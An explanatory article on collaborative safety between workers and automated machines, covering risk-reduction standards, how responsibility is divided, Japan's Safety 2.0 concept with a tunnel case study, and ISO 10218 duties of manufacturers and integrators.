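# Collaborative safety: how people and machines share responsibility for a common task

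## What it means for a person and a machine to share a task

Collaborative safety is the protection of people who work with or near automated machines, where the person, the machine and the conditions of the work each provide part of the protection. It matters in factories where robots work without fences, in cars that steer themselves while a driver watches the road, and in aircraft cockpits. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical technology, published a formal definition in February 2026 in its *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system*.

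Factories have traditionally relied almost entirely on fences to protect people from industrial robots, because an arm cannot hit someone it cannot reach. A hand tool such as a hammer moves only when somebody swings it, so safety depends mostly on the user's care. A robot that passes parts to a person moves by itself, unlike a hammer, and cannot be fenced off, because the person has to stand within its reach. The person must then be protected in some other way, and most disputes about safety in such workplaces are about who has to provide that protection and whether they can.

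### A robot arm at a bench

In a hypothetical workplace, a robot arm and a worker share a task with no barrier between them. The arm picks metal housings from a tray and carries them, one at a time, to the worker at a bench. The worker takes each housing from the gripper, presses a rubber seal into its groove and sets the finished part on a conveyor.

The figures are illustrative. The arm moves at 1.0 m/s. Its reaction time, from when a sensor detects a person to when the brakes begin to act, is 0.1 s, and braking to a stop takes another 0.3 s. Its effective mass, the mass a person in its path would feel at the point of contact, is 10 kg. The moving arm therefore has a kinetic energy of ½ × 10 × 1.0² = 5 joules, about as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar that has fallen half a metre.

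The arm's manufacturer has probably never seen this bench. An integrator combined the robot, gripper, workpiece and safeguards into a working installation, and it makes sense to judge that installation as a whole. An arm that is harmless with a foam block in its gripper may cut a hand when it holds a sharp-edged housing. According to ELE Times, this is why the working group behind ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, advises against the word "cobot" and describes the application, not the robot, as collaborative.

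### Separation, coexistence and collaboration

Researchers and manufacturers use many inconsistent names for the ways people and robots can work near each other. *Human Robot Collaboration*, a review of this vocabulary, describes it as "ambiguous and confusing". Two questions sort most cases well enough: whether the person can be in the machine's space while it moves, and whether the two work on the same task.

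In **separation**, the person stays out of the machine's space, as when the arm works inside a fence and drops housings down a chute for the worker to collect. In **coexistence**, the person and the machine share a space but have separate tasks, as when the arm stacks housings on a rack at one end of the bench while the worker packs boxes at the other. In **collaboration**, they also share the task, as in the running example, where the arm and the worker handle the same housing and neither can finish it alone.

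Standards differ in how they use these terms. The IEC uses "coexistence" as the wider term, which may or may not include collaboration. It is clearer to reserve the word for shared space with separate tasks, because a shared task deliberately brings people within the machine's reach. In one borderline case, a robot arm puts down a housing and withdraws before the worker reaches in. Some taxonomies give this arrangement its own level, but it still counts as collaboration under the definition in *Foundation for a classification of collaboration levels for human-robot cooperation in manufacturing* (2019), where a robot and a human share work on a single task. The safety question changes from how hard the arm might touch the worker to whether it has fully withdrawn.

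A car that keeps its lane and its distance while the driver supervises also collaborates with a person, more closely than the arm at the bench does. *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development* (2019) distinguishes shared control, in which a person and an automated system carry out one operation through one input, such as a steering wheel, from cooperative control, a broader form in which the machine supports some parts of a task. The arm and the worker cooperate in this broader sense, and an onlooker can tell who did what. In the car, both turn the same wheel, so it is much harder to establish after a crash who was steering.

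A pedestrian who crosses in front of that car coexists with it, because they share the road but no task. A colleague who walks past the bench coexists with the arm in the same way. The class describes a relation between one person and one machine, and a single machine can have several of these relations at once. Safeguards that suit the trained worker at the bench may not protect the colleague who walks past.

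### Hazard, risk and performance level

Most of the settled vocabulary of machine safety comes from ISO 12100, the basic international standard on the subject. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) is an identical national edition of the 2010 text. A **hazard** is a potential source of harm, and harm means physical injury or damage to health. Hazards at the bench include the moving arm, the edge of the housing, and the gap between gripper and bench top where a finger could get crushed. Designers have to assume that any hazard will eventually injure someone if nothing is done about it. **Risk** combines the probability of harm with its severity. The same arm moving at the same speed in an empty hall is still the same hazard, but the risk is close to nil.

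The 2010 edition does not define **tolerable risk**, the amount of risk that may remain. It uses the term "adequate risk reduction", which means at least what the law requires, given the state of the art. The draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, with legal requirements as the minimum. A note adds that this is usually the point at which further feasible measures or spending would bring no significant reduction. But a society might refuse to accept crushed fingers even where the next safeguard is expensive and helps only a little. The wording may change, since the German standards institute's listing, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), shows a draft of the revision open for comment until 14 September 2026.

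A **safety function** is a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. Slowing the arm when a laser scanner detects someone approaching is a safety function, but counting finished housings is not, even if the count is important to production.

Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by its **performance level** (PL), from a to e, with e the most reliable. Each level corresponds to a range of probabilities of a dangerous failure per hour of operation, from between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for level a to between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million for level e. The level an installation needs depends on how serious the possible injury is, how often a person is exposed, and whether the person could avoid it. According to an unofficial web summary titled *ISO 12100:2010*, the lowest risk on all three factors leads to level a, and the highest risk on all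 three leads to level e.

The worker stands at the bench all shift and can hardly dodge an arm that moves at 1.0 m/s, so the required level depends on how severe an injury the arm could cause. It is level e if the injury could be lasting and level c if it could be no worse than a bruise. A designer who makes the arm gentler therefore also lowers the reliability required of the electronics. The level covers only reliability, so a level e scanner that points the wrong way will still fail to detect the worker.

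### Three steps of risk reduction, in order

ISO 12100 prescribes three kinds of protective measure and the sequence in which designers must apply them.

1. **Inherently safe design** removes a hazard, or lowers its risk, through features of the machine itself. The integrator can have the edges of the housing rounded, or widen the gap above the bench top until a hand fits through it unharmed. Limiting mass or speed belongs here too. Because energy grows with the square of speed, running the arm at 0.5 m/s cuts its 5 joules to 1.25, whereas halving the mass would only bring them down to 2.5.
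2. **Safeguards** come next, where design alone cannot practicably do enough. These are physical guards, or protective devices such as the scanner. Complementary measures such as the emergency stop button belong to the same step.
3. **Information for use** covers what is left: warning signs, signals, the instruction handbook, advice on training and gloves.

The designer must tell the user about the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these steps. In a factory, the user is mainly the employer, who adds working procedures, supervision, training and protective equipment, though some risk remains even then.

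The order matters because each step down leaves more to the person. An arm designed to move slowly does so whether or not the worker is tired. A scanner protects the worker only while it functions and nobody has taped over it. A warning protects only someone who has read it, remembers it, and has time to act when the arm comes. Standards Malaysia gives the same reason, saying that inherent measures are likely to stay effective, while "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be violated" and people may not follow instructions. The designer's warnings may therefore never replace the first two steps.

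The analysis also has to include **foreseeable misuse**, which is use that the designer did not intend but that follows from easily predicted human behaviour. If seals sometimes roll off the bench and under the arm, somebody will reach for them, and the designer cannot answer that the worker should have behaved properly.

The word "practicable" leaves the most room for interpretation. At 0.5 m/s each housing takes twice as long to arrive, and the employer bought the arm to save time. ISO 12100 puts safety over the whole life of the machine first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then ease of use, and finally cost. That ranking rules out keeping the higher speed and adding a sticker merely because a sticker is cheap. But it does not specify how slow an arm can get before it no longer does its job, and two competent integrators could disagree about that. Collaboration makes the problem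 harder because a closed fence, the most dependable safeguard of the second step, would make the shared task impossible.

### Four meanings of responsibility

"The worker is responsible for safety at the bench" can mean at least four things, and an argument that shifts between them usually assigns the worker too much responsibility. *Hart on Responsibility* discusses a story the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used to illustrate these different meanings. A sea captain was responsible for his passengers. He got drunk and was responsible for the loss of his ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A court later held him responsible for his negligence. The storms could be a cause of the loss even though they had no duties and could not be tried in court.

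*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's scheme to automated systems. It distinguishes being a cause, having a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible, and it divides roles into tasks and duties. For work shared with a machine, it is useful to separate tasks and duties completely and to add authority as a third category.

| Sense | The question it answers | At the bench | Can a machine have it? |
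|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Who does this part of the work? | The arm carries the housing; the worker fits the seal | Yes |
| Authority | Who may start, stop or change it? | The worker may press stop; the integrator sets the speed | Yes, within limits that people set |
| Duty of care | Who must take care beforehand that nobody gets hurt? | Integrator, employer and worker, each for a part | No |
| Liability | Who must answer or pay afterwards? | Whoever meets the legal conditions | No |

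The "no" in the last two rows is the standard position in law and the dominant one in philosophy. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and Porter and colleagues give the further reason that such a system cannot choose to act differently. Companies, by contrast, can owe duties and be liable. So an integrator can give the arm the task of slowing down near people, but a person or a company still has the duty to ensure that it does, and describing that duty as transferred to the machine only obscures who holds it.

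A person can also breach a duty without being liable for negligence. In the common law that Porter and colleagues describe, a duty of care is a duty to avoid harming others through negligence, judged by what a reasonable person in the same function would do. Liability for negligence requires four things: a duty, a breach of it, harm that the breach caused, and harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. An integrator who forgets to connect the scanner is in breach of duty from the first day, but owes no compensation for negligence until someone gets hurt.

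Being a cause is weaker than any of this. Porter and colleagues suggest a test by which a cause is any necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. If the arm strikes the worker's hand, the position of the hand, the speed of the arm and the failed scanner are all causes by this test. Listing the hand's position as a cause in an accident report therefore doesn't imply that the worker was at fault.

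### The consistency rule

These distinctions make it possible to state a test for whether a division of responsibility is reasonable. Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who study how people and automated vehicles can drive together, proposed it in 2012, and *Meaningful human control* (2021) restates it: ability should not be smaller than authority, and authority should not be smaller than responsibility. In short,

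responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

Nobody should bear more responsibility than their ability and authority allow. Ability includes skill and whatever else the person needs to perceive the situation, choose an action and carry it out, above all enough time. Authority is what the person is allowed to do, which the designer usually decides long before the shift begins. Responsibility means both the duty a person has beforehand and the blame that may follow.

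In practice, people are sometimes given responsibility without authority, or authority they are unable to use. A worker who must keep the bench safe but may not touch the speed setting has the first problem. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which offers a way to measure how much a human contributes to an outcome, describes this as a double bind in which operators answer to others for results that their actions hardly influence. The second problem arises when a designer gives a human the final say but no time to use it. *Meaningful human control* rejects such authority as insufficient. Porter and colleagues similarly want roles to be clearly stated, suited to the context, achievable for the person who holds them and compatible with that person's other tasks. Their example of an unachievable role is a driver who must take over from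 an automated car instantly.

The rule is a principle of good design without legal force, and designers sometimes break it knowingly. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated driving, an experimental car could take over in an emergency that left the driver too little time to react. The driver kept the authority to override the car because the law required it at the time. Breaking the rule seems defensible here, since authority that exceeds ability does little damage as long as nobody later treats it as proof of responsibility, so the first inequality is more important to uphold.

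Suppose the employer's instructions make the worker at the bench responsible for pressing the stop button if the arm leaves its path, and the worker has the authority to press it. Suppose also that noticing the fault and pressing the button takes half a second, which is quick for someone who is looking at a seal. The arm travels 0.5 m in that time, another 0.1 m during its own reaction time, and 0.15 m while it brakes, if it brakes evenly. It therefore travels 0.75 m before stopping, and the worker's hands are perhaps 0.3 m from the gripper. Because the worker is not able to prevent the blow, the responsibility for preventing it must lie with those who chose the speed and the safeguards, whatever the instructions say.

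At 0.25 m/s, with the same reaction and stopping times, the arm would travel about 0.19 m, and a worker who was watching could stop it. But the worker's job is to fit seals, and nobody can do that properly while watching the arm. So even at the lower speed, the stop button is a useful extra but a poor basis for a duty. Other duties pass the test because the worker has time to do them and needs nobody's permission. These include leaving the scanner uncovered, reporting a cracked scanner window, and refusing a housing with a torn edge.

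## Collaborative safety as a defined concept

IEC Guide 127 (February 2026) defines collaborative safety as the state, reached after risk reduction, in which humans, machines and the operational context "mutually associate to provide protective measures". At a bench with a scanner, for example, the scanner, the worker who keeps it uncovered and a floor plan that keeps stacked boxes out of its view all contribute to safety.

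### The definition taken apart

The definition describes a state of the whole installation, so a manufacturer cannot sell a robot with collaborative safety built in. Guide 127 has a separate term, "collaborative safety system", for the hardware or software that achieves this state together with a person in the intended surroundings. At the bench, the scanner and the program that slows the arm would be such a system. If the worker hangs a coat over the scanner, collaborative safety is lost even though the system is still in place.

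Humans, machines and the operational context must each supply some of the protection. The worker contributes by reporting a cracked scanner window, and the robot arm by slowing down when someone approaches. The context contributes through good lighting, a marked walkway and a delivery schedule that keeps trolleys away during the shift. Someone at the company has to arrange all of these, but the definition lists only the sources of protection, not who must provide it.

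The main reason for the approach is that risk changes while people work. According to a note to the definition, collaborative safety is useful because it keeps risks that fluctuate during operation at tolerable levels. The guide's introduction adds that the risks from the machine, the person and the surroundings can change independently. Over one shift at the bench, the worker tires, the gripper pads wear down and a delivery blocks the walkway, but the integrator finished the risk assessment months earlier. In *新しい安全の思想*, lecture slides on the new approach, the Japanese safety researcher Masao Mukaidono (2026) says standards writers should consider it when further risk reduction would depend on people's attention and overburden them, or when the operating environment keeps changing.

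The word "collaborative" describes the protection, and the work need not be collaborative. Another note extends the concept to coexistence, so it covers a colleague who walks past the bench as well as the worker who takes the housings.

Guide 127 is for people who write standards, and an integrator cannot certify a bench against it. It supplements two older guides, ISO/IEC Guide 51 on safety aspects in standards generally and IEC Guide 116 on low-voltage equipment. IEC committees must follow provisions that use "shall" but may depart from those that use "should". The IEC also offers the principles as a reference for designers, service providers and regulators, and intends them for homes and recreation as well as workplaces. Guide 127 does not apply to publications on medical devices, because ISO/IEC Guide 63 covers them.

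The guide is only 13 pages long and leaves much for later. The IEC is still studying how to categorise risks and how to treat different types of user, such as professionals, unskilled users, maintenance staff and supervisors. This gap matters for the bench, where a technician who opens the arm's casing needs quite different protection from the worker who fits seals.

### Safety 0.0, 1.0 and 2.0

The idea came from Japan, where Mukaidono sorts approaches to safety into three stages. In **Safety 0.0**, people work in the danger zone and avoid harm by paying attention. Employers provide training and manuals, and the basic rule is that everyone looks after their own safety.

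In **Safety 1.0**, engineers first make the machine safe, then tell the user about the remaining risk. Ueoka (2022), in *Safety2.0 に基づいたトンネルの安全管理*, on tunnel construction safety, gives its two principles as isolation, which keeps people away from dangerous machines, and stopping, which allows people to approach a machine only when it is still. According to Mukaidono, Safety 1.0's weakness is irregular work, such as adjustment and inspection, which takes people back into the danger zone.

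In **Safety 2.0**, people, machines and surroundings exchange digital information, and the machine responds to where people are. Mukaidono calls the goal collaborative safety and uses "Safety 2.0" for the technology that achieves it. Each stage adds to the earlier ones, so a worker in a Safety 2.0 factory still needs training and the machine still needs guards.

The numbered stages overlap, both in technology and in time. A laser scanner that stops the arm when someone steps too close already uses information about a person, yet it applies the stopping principle of Safety 1.0. Ueoka places most construction work at Safety 0.0, because it still relies on teaching workers to spot dangers and on routines such as pointing at a hazard and calling it out.

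Mukaidono was advocating the concept by 2015, according to *Human and robot coexistence, collaboration, and cooperation for industrial and service/social applications* (2024), a seminar presentation. The Institute of Global Safety Promotion (IGSAP), which exists to spread the concept, began in July 2016 and had 42 full member organisations in June 2026. The concept reached an international audience through *Safety in the future* (2020), a white paper from the IEC's Market Strategy Board. Kazuhiko Tsutsumi of Mitsubishi Electric directed the project, and Coen van Gulijk of the Dutch research organisation TNO contributed substantially. According to a presentation by Fujita (2025), Japan's economy ministry supported the white paper, and Japan then proposed Guide 127 and led the work on it.

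KAN's *White Paper*, a summary by the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, lists the white paper's main recommendations. They include moving from separating people and machines to achieving safety through cooperation, and using more psychology and sociology in standards. The white paper also recommends using "leading" indicators, which give warning before anyone gets hurt, alongside accident statistics. Its most provocative recommendation is to consider that humans may not be the smartest component of the system. If they are not, that is a reason not to make a person responsible for catching the machine's errors, because people should not be responsible for more than they are able to do.

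The definition changed between 2020 and 2026. In the white paper's version, which the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2024) cites, people, machines and their surroundings achieve collaborative safety by exchanging digital information and working together. Guide 127's definition does not mention digital information and requires protective measures instead. The later wording seems better, because a workplace full of sensors could meet the earlier definition without protecting anybody, and because a marked walkway can count under the later one even though it transmits no data.

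### What information the three-part model uses

The white paper calls its framework the "tripartite system for safety". Information passes both ways between people, machines and the environment, and safety depends on how all three interact. Mukaidono's slides list the kinds of information involved, and the uses at the bench are illustrations.

| Element | Information | Possible use at the bench |
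|---|---|---|
| Human | Lasting: role, qualifications, experience. Changing: health, movements, fatigue | The arm runs at full speed only with a worker trained to use it |
| Machine | State: speed, program, stopped or running. Warnings: collision, sharp objects | A lamp tells the worker that the next housing has a sharp edge |
| Environment | Situation: surroundings, faults. Plans: workload, procedures, changes of task | The arm slows while a delivery crosses the walkway |

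Some of these items can be known much more reliably than others. The controller measures the arm's speed many times a second, but a qualification record may be out of date, and fatigue has to be inferred from signs such as pulse or slower movement. A designer who lets the arm run faster because the worker seems rested is relying on the least reliable information in the table.

### Stop-or-go control and graded responses

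A machine with more information can do more than stop. *Four Elements Collaborative Safety*, a brochure from IDEC, which sells safety equipment and promotes the concept, contrasts Safety 1.0 with Safety 2.0. A Safety 1.0 system has two states. It lets the machine run if it can confirm that conditions are safe, and stops it otherwise. A Safety 2.0 system has several states and adjusts how the machine runs according to the condition of the people and the environment.

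If a colleague passes the bench 60 times in a shift and spends 10 seconds near the arm each time, an arm that stops whenever the colleague is near loses 10 minutes of work. An arm that slows to half speed instead loses the equivalent of 5 minutes, and it moves with a quarter of its usual energy while the colleague is near. IDEC presents this as safety without downtime. The saving also removes a motive for tampering, because somebody will eventually want to switch off a scanner that keeps halting production.

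Graded control is harder to get right, though. A stop-or-go system checks a single condition and stops if it can't tell whether that condition is met. With graded control, an engineer has to show that every speed is safe in the conditions that trigger it, and decide what the arm does when information is missing or contradictory. Stopping is usually the only defensible choice in that case, so a good graded system still includes stop-or-go control as a fallback.

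### The tunnel system, step by step

Shimizu Corporation, a Japanese construction company, applied the concept while building a 2,679 m western section of the Takimurozaka road tunnel in Kumamoto. Its system protects people during mucking, when heavy machines clear broken rock from the tunnel face, the end where digging takes place. Kojima, Fujii and colleagues (2020) describe the system in *Introduction of the New Safety Concept "Safety2.0" to Reduce the Risk* as part of a larger programme that collects data from people, machines and the environment on site.

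Separation alone could not work there because machine operators and the person watching the rock crusher have to be in the area, as Okuda (2020) explains in *人と重機の接触災害リスク低減システムの開発*, an account of the system's first version. Shimizu Corporation identified four ways somebody could get hit: a person walks into the area, another machine hits an operator who has climbed out of a cab, an operator fails to notice a person, or a person fails to notice a machine.

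The first version, installed in 2019, tracked people with radio beacons. Everyone wore a tag, and receivers every 10 m along the tunnel picked up its signal. When the system detected an intruder, white lights at the face began to alternate with red ones and a loudspeaker sounded. Other devices warned of an operator leaving a cab or a person in a machine's blind spot. The operators had to stop their machines by hand, so the last step depended on their attention.

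Ueoka describes an improved version that replaced the beacons with cameras and seat sensors and made stopping automatic. It works as follows.

1. During mucking, nobody may enter the area at the face except operators in their cabs, and operators may not get out there. Cameras watch for people entering.
2. If a person enters, a control unit switches on red lights and horns and stops all three machines: the wheel loader, the backhoe and the breaker.
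3. If a person comes near a machine's blind spot, a camera on that machine sends a signal by radio, with the same result.
4. If an operator leaves the seat, a sensor in it triggers the alarm and the stop, which protects the operator from the other machines.
5. The person in charge of the face reads the cause on a control panel, removes it and clears the alarm. The system does not allow anyone to clear it while the cause remains.

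Each cab also has a switch that lets the operator signal a stop, with a different sound from the intrusion alarm. The machines only stop or go, so this prominent example of Safety 2.0 mostly enforces the Safety 1.0 principles of isolation and stopping in a place where no fence could stand. Exchanging information adds coordination, since a person near the backhoe causes the loader to stop too, and operators need not work out from someone's gestures whether to halt. Previously, colleagues signalled with laser pointers and hand movements, and stopping every machine took time. After the first version was installed, operators told Okuda's team that they no longer hesitated.

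### What changed at the tunnel

Ueoka reports four to six intrusion alarms a day in April, when the system was new, and almost none by December. Most of the early intrusions had a good reason. Workers went in to check for loose rock, sort steel pipes or deal with a machine fault, and some were operators who had left their cabs. The ban had never allowed for these tasks. Shimizu Corporation had expected some exceptions, but counting them showed how common they were.

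The company therefore added remote-control buttons at the boundary and in the cabs. A worker who needs to enter presses the button and checks that the machines have stopped before going in. Workers kept using the buttons, and Ueoka counts these deliberate alarms separately from intrusions.

The fall in alarms is encouraging but overstates the change in behaviour. Some entries moved from one count to the other, although a person who enters after stopping the machines is much safer than one who walks in while they are running. The early figures also include false alarms from the old beacon system, so better detection may explain part of the fall. The company was training its workers at the same time, and there was no comparison tunnel. Ueoka credits much of the result to the workers' help in improving the system. If that is right, buying the equipment alone would be unlikely to reproduce it.

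Okuda's earlier figures support the same conclusion. Supervisors initially had to remind people about the safe walkway roughly three times a shift, but reminders became less frequent as people got used to the system. Productivity dropped at first, then recovered because workers, unprompted, found ways to leave their cabs less often.

A survey provides weaker support. Kawata (2025), in *建設業におけるウェルビーイング重視の動き*, a presentation by an IGSAP board member, describes a questionnaire for 33 employees at a site with the system. They rated ten matters from 1 to 5 for the periods before and after the system was introduced. These included safety culture, supervision, their own health and their understanding of human error. The survey therefore measured attitudes and perceptions, not accidents, among people who knew what the system was supposed to achieve.

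Even accident counts from one tunnel would probably have shown little about the system's effect. Kawata reports 223 deaths in the whole Japanese construction industry in 2023, and a single site can go years without a fatal collision whatever system it uses. Intrusions are a sensible leading indicator because they are frequent enough to count and directly expose people to the danger. But nobody has shown from these data how many injuries the system prevents. Most of the evidence also comes from the company or from IGSAP, which promotes the concept and certified that the system conforms to it.

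### When the information is wrong

A machine that relies on information about people can injure someone if that information is wrong. Okuda found that the beacons could put a tag's position off by about 10 m. Soon after the start, the system often sounded alarms when there was no intruder, because steel equipment and the loader reflected the radio signals. Engineers adjusted the signal thresholds and moved the boundary receivers in steps of 50 cm until the false alarms stopped.

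Shimizu, Hamajima and colleagues (2020), at Japan's national occupational safety institute, measured the problem under more controlled conditions in *トンネル用建設機械による労働災害防止に関する研究*. They set up a mock tunnel 10 m long and 5 m wide, divided it into four zones and compared beacon positions with camera footage. The beacons gave the correct zone 42% of the time, a neighbouring zone 41% of the time and an entirely wrong one 17% of the time. The beacons also could not keep up with a mobile robot at its usual 1.35 to 1.8 m/s, so the team had to slow it to 0.9 m/s. They judged the beacons too inaccurate for safety.

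Ultra-wideband radio, which measures distance from the travel time of very short pulses, did better, with an accuracy of about 80%. But it also made errors on a cleaning line with transfer robots. Steel columns reflected the signal, and the system sometimes recorded a worker as outside the room when they were inside it. At one point a moving robot arm probably blocked the direct signal, and the system overestimated a worker's distance. That error is especially bad because the machine that endangers the worker also makes it harder for the system to locate them.

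Designers can allow for the error. In the tunnel, Shimizu Corporation drew the no-entry line about 10 m back from the danger area, so that even a badly placed tag would trigger the alarm in time. This works where there is enough space. At the bench, the worker's hands are about 0.3 m from the gripper, so no boundary can allow for an error of several metres.

Whether a system fails safely also matters. A beacon system cannot detect someone who has forgotten their tag or whose tag has a flat battery, so the machines keep running. Stopping the machines when a signal is lost is safer, but this protects only people the system has already detected. Cameras avoid this weakness, but using machine learning to recognise people introduces others. The objection therefore applies to any system that lets a machine run dangerously on a single uncertain source of information. It is much weaker where a speed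 limit or another independent safeguard still protects the person when the information is wrong.

### Tracking workers

The human row of the three-part model includes personnel and medical information. Shimizu and colleagues want a machine to run only when a worker's identity and authorisation match the task, and their ultra-wideband tags carried both. They also hope to record temperature and pulse so that a supervisor can detect heatstroke and send help quickly. An employer could use the same data to see who rests too often or whose health is declining. Okuda attributes part of the change in behaviour in the tunnel to workers knowing that the system was monitoring them.

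Much of the protection works without identifying anyone. The backhoe must stop for anyone in its blind spot, and a seat sensor only needs to detect that the seat is empty. Shimizu Corporation replaced tags with cameras and seat sensors mainly because the tags were unreliable and a burden to maintain, but the change also meant that people no longer had to carry a transmitter linked to their name. The cameras still film people, so it still matters how long the company keeps the images and who may see them.

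Checks on qualifications and health do require identifying people, so the reply to the privacy objection is weaker for them. A reasonable test is whether a specific safety function would fail without a given item of data. A badge reader that lets only trained staff change the arm's speed at the bench passes this test, but a continuous pulse record for someone fitting seals in a cool hall almost certainly does not. The tunnel example also shows that counts can be useful without names, because the company learned that its rule ignored necessary work and added a button to fix the problem.

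### Weak design and the burden on workers

The most important objection for the division of responsibility is that the concept could excuse weak design. A manufacturer might leave an arm fast and heavy on the assumption that a scanner, a tag and an attentive worker will make up for it. On paper, inherently safe design still comes first, because Guide 127 mainly supplements safeguarding, the second of the three steps of risk reduction, along with measures taken by the user. Shimizu and colleagues restrict their system to the risk left after all three steps and say it does not replace training or management.

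One of Mukaidono's examples follows this order. A collaborative robot already has limited speed and torque and stops when it touches someone. The Safety 2.0 version keeps these limits and adds a capacitive sensor, which detects a nearby body electrically, so that the arm stops before contact. If the sensor fails, a slow arm pushes the worker, but the failure would be dangerous if an integrator had used the sensor to justify a faster arm. No definition can prevent integrators from doing this, because designers only have to reduce risk as far as is practicable, and a good sensor makes it tempting to call further design changes impracticable.

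Relying on the worker is even more tempting, because a sign costs less than a sensor. Mukaidono points out that a no-entry sign informs people but does not ensure that they stay out. They may overlook it, misunderstand it or take a shortcut anyway, so putting it up does not establish that the risk has fallen. Mukaidono would check whether somebody identified the person approaching, and whether that person noticed the sign, understood it and stayed out. These reasons for ignoring a sign do not include one found in the tunnel, where many of the people who crossed the line had work to do on the other side. A clearer sign would not have changed that.

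Mukaidono criticises managers more bluntly. On building sites, he argues, companies leave the remaining risk to human management even though this does not reduce it to a tolerable level. In his slides, he asks managers to tell workers this, to recognise that they are making the people on site responsible for preventing harm, and to plan technical measures with a deadline. At the bench, an employer who relies on the stop button until a scanner arrives would have to admit to the worker that the button is not enough and give a date for the scanner.

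## What manufacturers, integrators, employers and workers each owe

The robot standard ISO 10218 offers little help to an employer who wants to follow Mukaidono's advice, because ISO wrote it mainly for the companies that build and install robots. The current edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has two parts. Part 1 is for the manufacturer, who sells "partly completed machinery", an arm and its controller without a tool or a task. Part 2 is for the integrator, who adds the tool and sets the task. ISO lists employers and workers only among the "others" whom the resulting level of safety can affect.

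Employers still have many duties, mostly under workplace safety law. Each party in the chain reduces the risks it can control and tells the next party about those that remain. This works only if the next party can understand the information and the information still matches the machine they have.

ISO standards are voluntary, so these duties bind nobody until a contract or a law gives them force.

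### How the robot standard grew

ISO published Part 1 of ISO 10218 in 2006, then revised it and added Part 2 in 2011. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compare the 2011 and 2025 editions clause by clause. The 2011 edition of Part 2 briefly named four methods of collaboration but did not explain how to implement them. ISO added that guidance in 2016 with ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that set limits on force, pressure and speed. For the next nine years, integrators of collaborative applications had to combine the two documents.

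The revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), and absorbed most of the specification. The method for calculating how far a robot must stay from a person is now in a normative annex, which anyone claiming to follow the standard must apply, but the tables of contact limits are in an informative annex, which only offers guidance.

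Hartmann and colleagues' comparison is detailed but needs checking. For example, it describes the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 as a global document that no longer depends on European endorsement, even though Europe adopted Part 1 as EN ISO 10218-1:2025. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the British version of that edition.

### The manufacturer's incomplete machine

The manufacturer has to assess the robot's risks using the method in ISO 12100, design it accordingly and test the result. Part 1 covers only misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. A manufacturer can foresee that somebody will enter the wrong weight for a tool, but not that rubber seals will roll under the arm at one particular bench. The integrator has to deal with hazards like the seals. Part 1's list of significant hazards has shrunk from ten groups to seven because it now covers only the robot before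 integration.

Until 2025, the standard generally required performance level d for every robot's safety functions. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, explains that this ruled out simpler requirements for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. In a **Class I** robot, the moving arm weighs at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves at no more than 250 mm/s. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is **Class II**. The limits apply to what the arm can do without safety functions restraining it. The arm at the bench can move at 1.0 m/s, so it is Class II, and capping its speed at 0.25 m/s in software would not move it to Class I.

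According to Hartmann and colleagues, the safety functions of a Class II robot need level d, while those of a Class I robot need only level b. A function that barely meets level d fails dangerously about once in a million hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is once in 500 years for one robot, or once every five years in a factory with a hundred of them. A function that barely meets level b would fail dangerously once in 50 years, or every six months in the same factory. Such a failure removes the protection but injures someone only if they are in the robot's way at the time. Class I robots are light and slow, which is why the lower level seems acceptable for them.

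Both parts also have a normative annex that sets minimum levels for individual safety functions. At the bench, the minimum for a Class II robot raises the level required for a bruise from c to d, while the level for a lasting injury stays at e. This spares integrators a judgement that is easy to get wrong, but it also reduces the incentive to make a Class II arm gentler.

The manufacturer's last duty is to give the integrator the robot's safety data. The instruction handbook must give the performance level, failure probability and response time of each safety function. If no function limits the robot's stopping time or distance, the manufacturer must measure both at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach. Without these figures, the integrator would not know, for example, that an arm takes 0.3 s to brake, and longer with a heavier tool.

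### The integrator's assessment of the whole application

ISO defines a robot application as the robot with its tool, the workpieces, the task program and the machinery that supports the task. At the bench, this includes the sharp-edged housings and the tray they come from. The integrator must assess all of it, including foreseeable misuse.

The 2011 edition listed ten tasks for the risk assessment, mainly in operation, setting and maintenance. Hartmann and colleagues count 22 in the new edition, which covers the whole life of the installation, including commissioning, changes to the application, software integration, reinstallation and disposal. The longer list is useful because people are often closest to a robot when it is not doing its normal job. For example, if the employer moves the bench to another hall, somebody has to stand beside the arm during its first movements there, perhaps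 before anyone has tested the scanner in its new position.

If the application relies on keeping contact gentle, the integrator also has to work out where the arm could touch the worker and measure the force and pressure there. The obligation to measure is in the main text, but the method is in an informative annex, so the integrator may choose another suitable method but may not skip the measurement and rely on the manufacturer's claims about the robot. Contact with the head or face needs its own assessment.

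Both parts have new cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer and the integrator must assess whether somebody could tamper with the controls and, if that could endanger people, take measures such as requiring users to log in. Somebody who reached the bench controller over the factory network and raised the speed limit from 0.5 to 1.0 m/s would quadruple the energy of a collision. The standard therefore requires a checksum for the safety settings, a short code calculated from them that changes when any setting does. An employer who records the code can check in seconds whether somebody has changed the limits.

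Finally, the integrator writes the handbook for the finished application. Its section of the standard has grown from 10 subsections to 23, and the employer at the bench should learn from the handbook:

- what each safety function does, how reliable it is, how quickly it responds and how the integrator set it
- which parts of the arm can touch a person, with their effective masses and contact areas, and which limits apply
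- how many people the monitoring can cope with, and the stopping distances it assumes
- how to maintain the installation and what to do in an emergency
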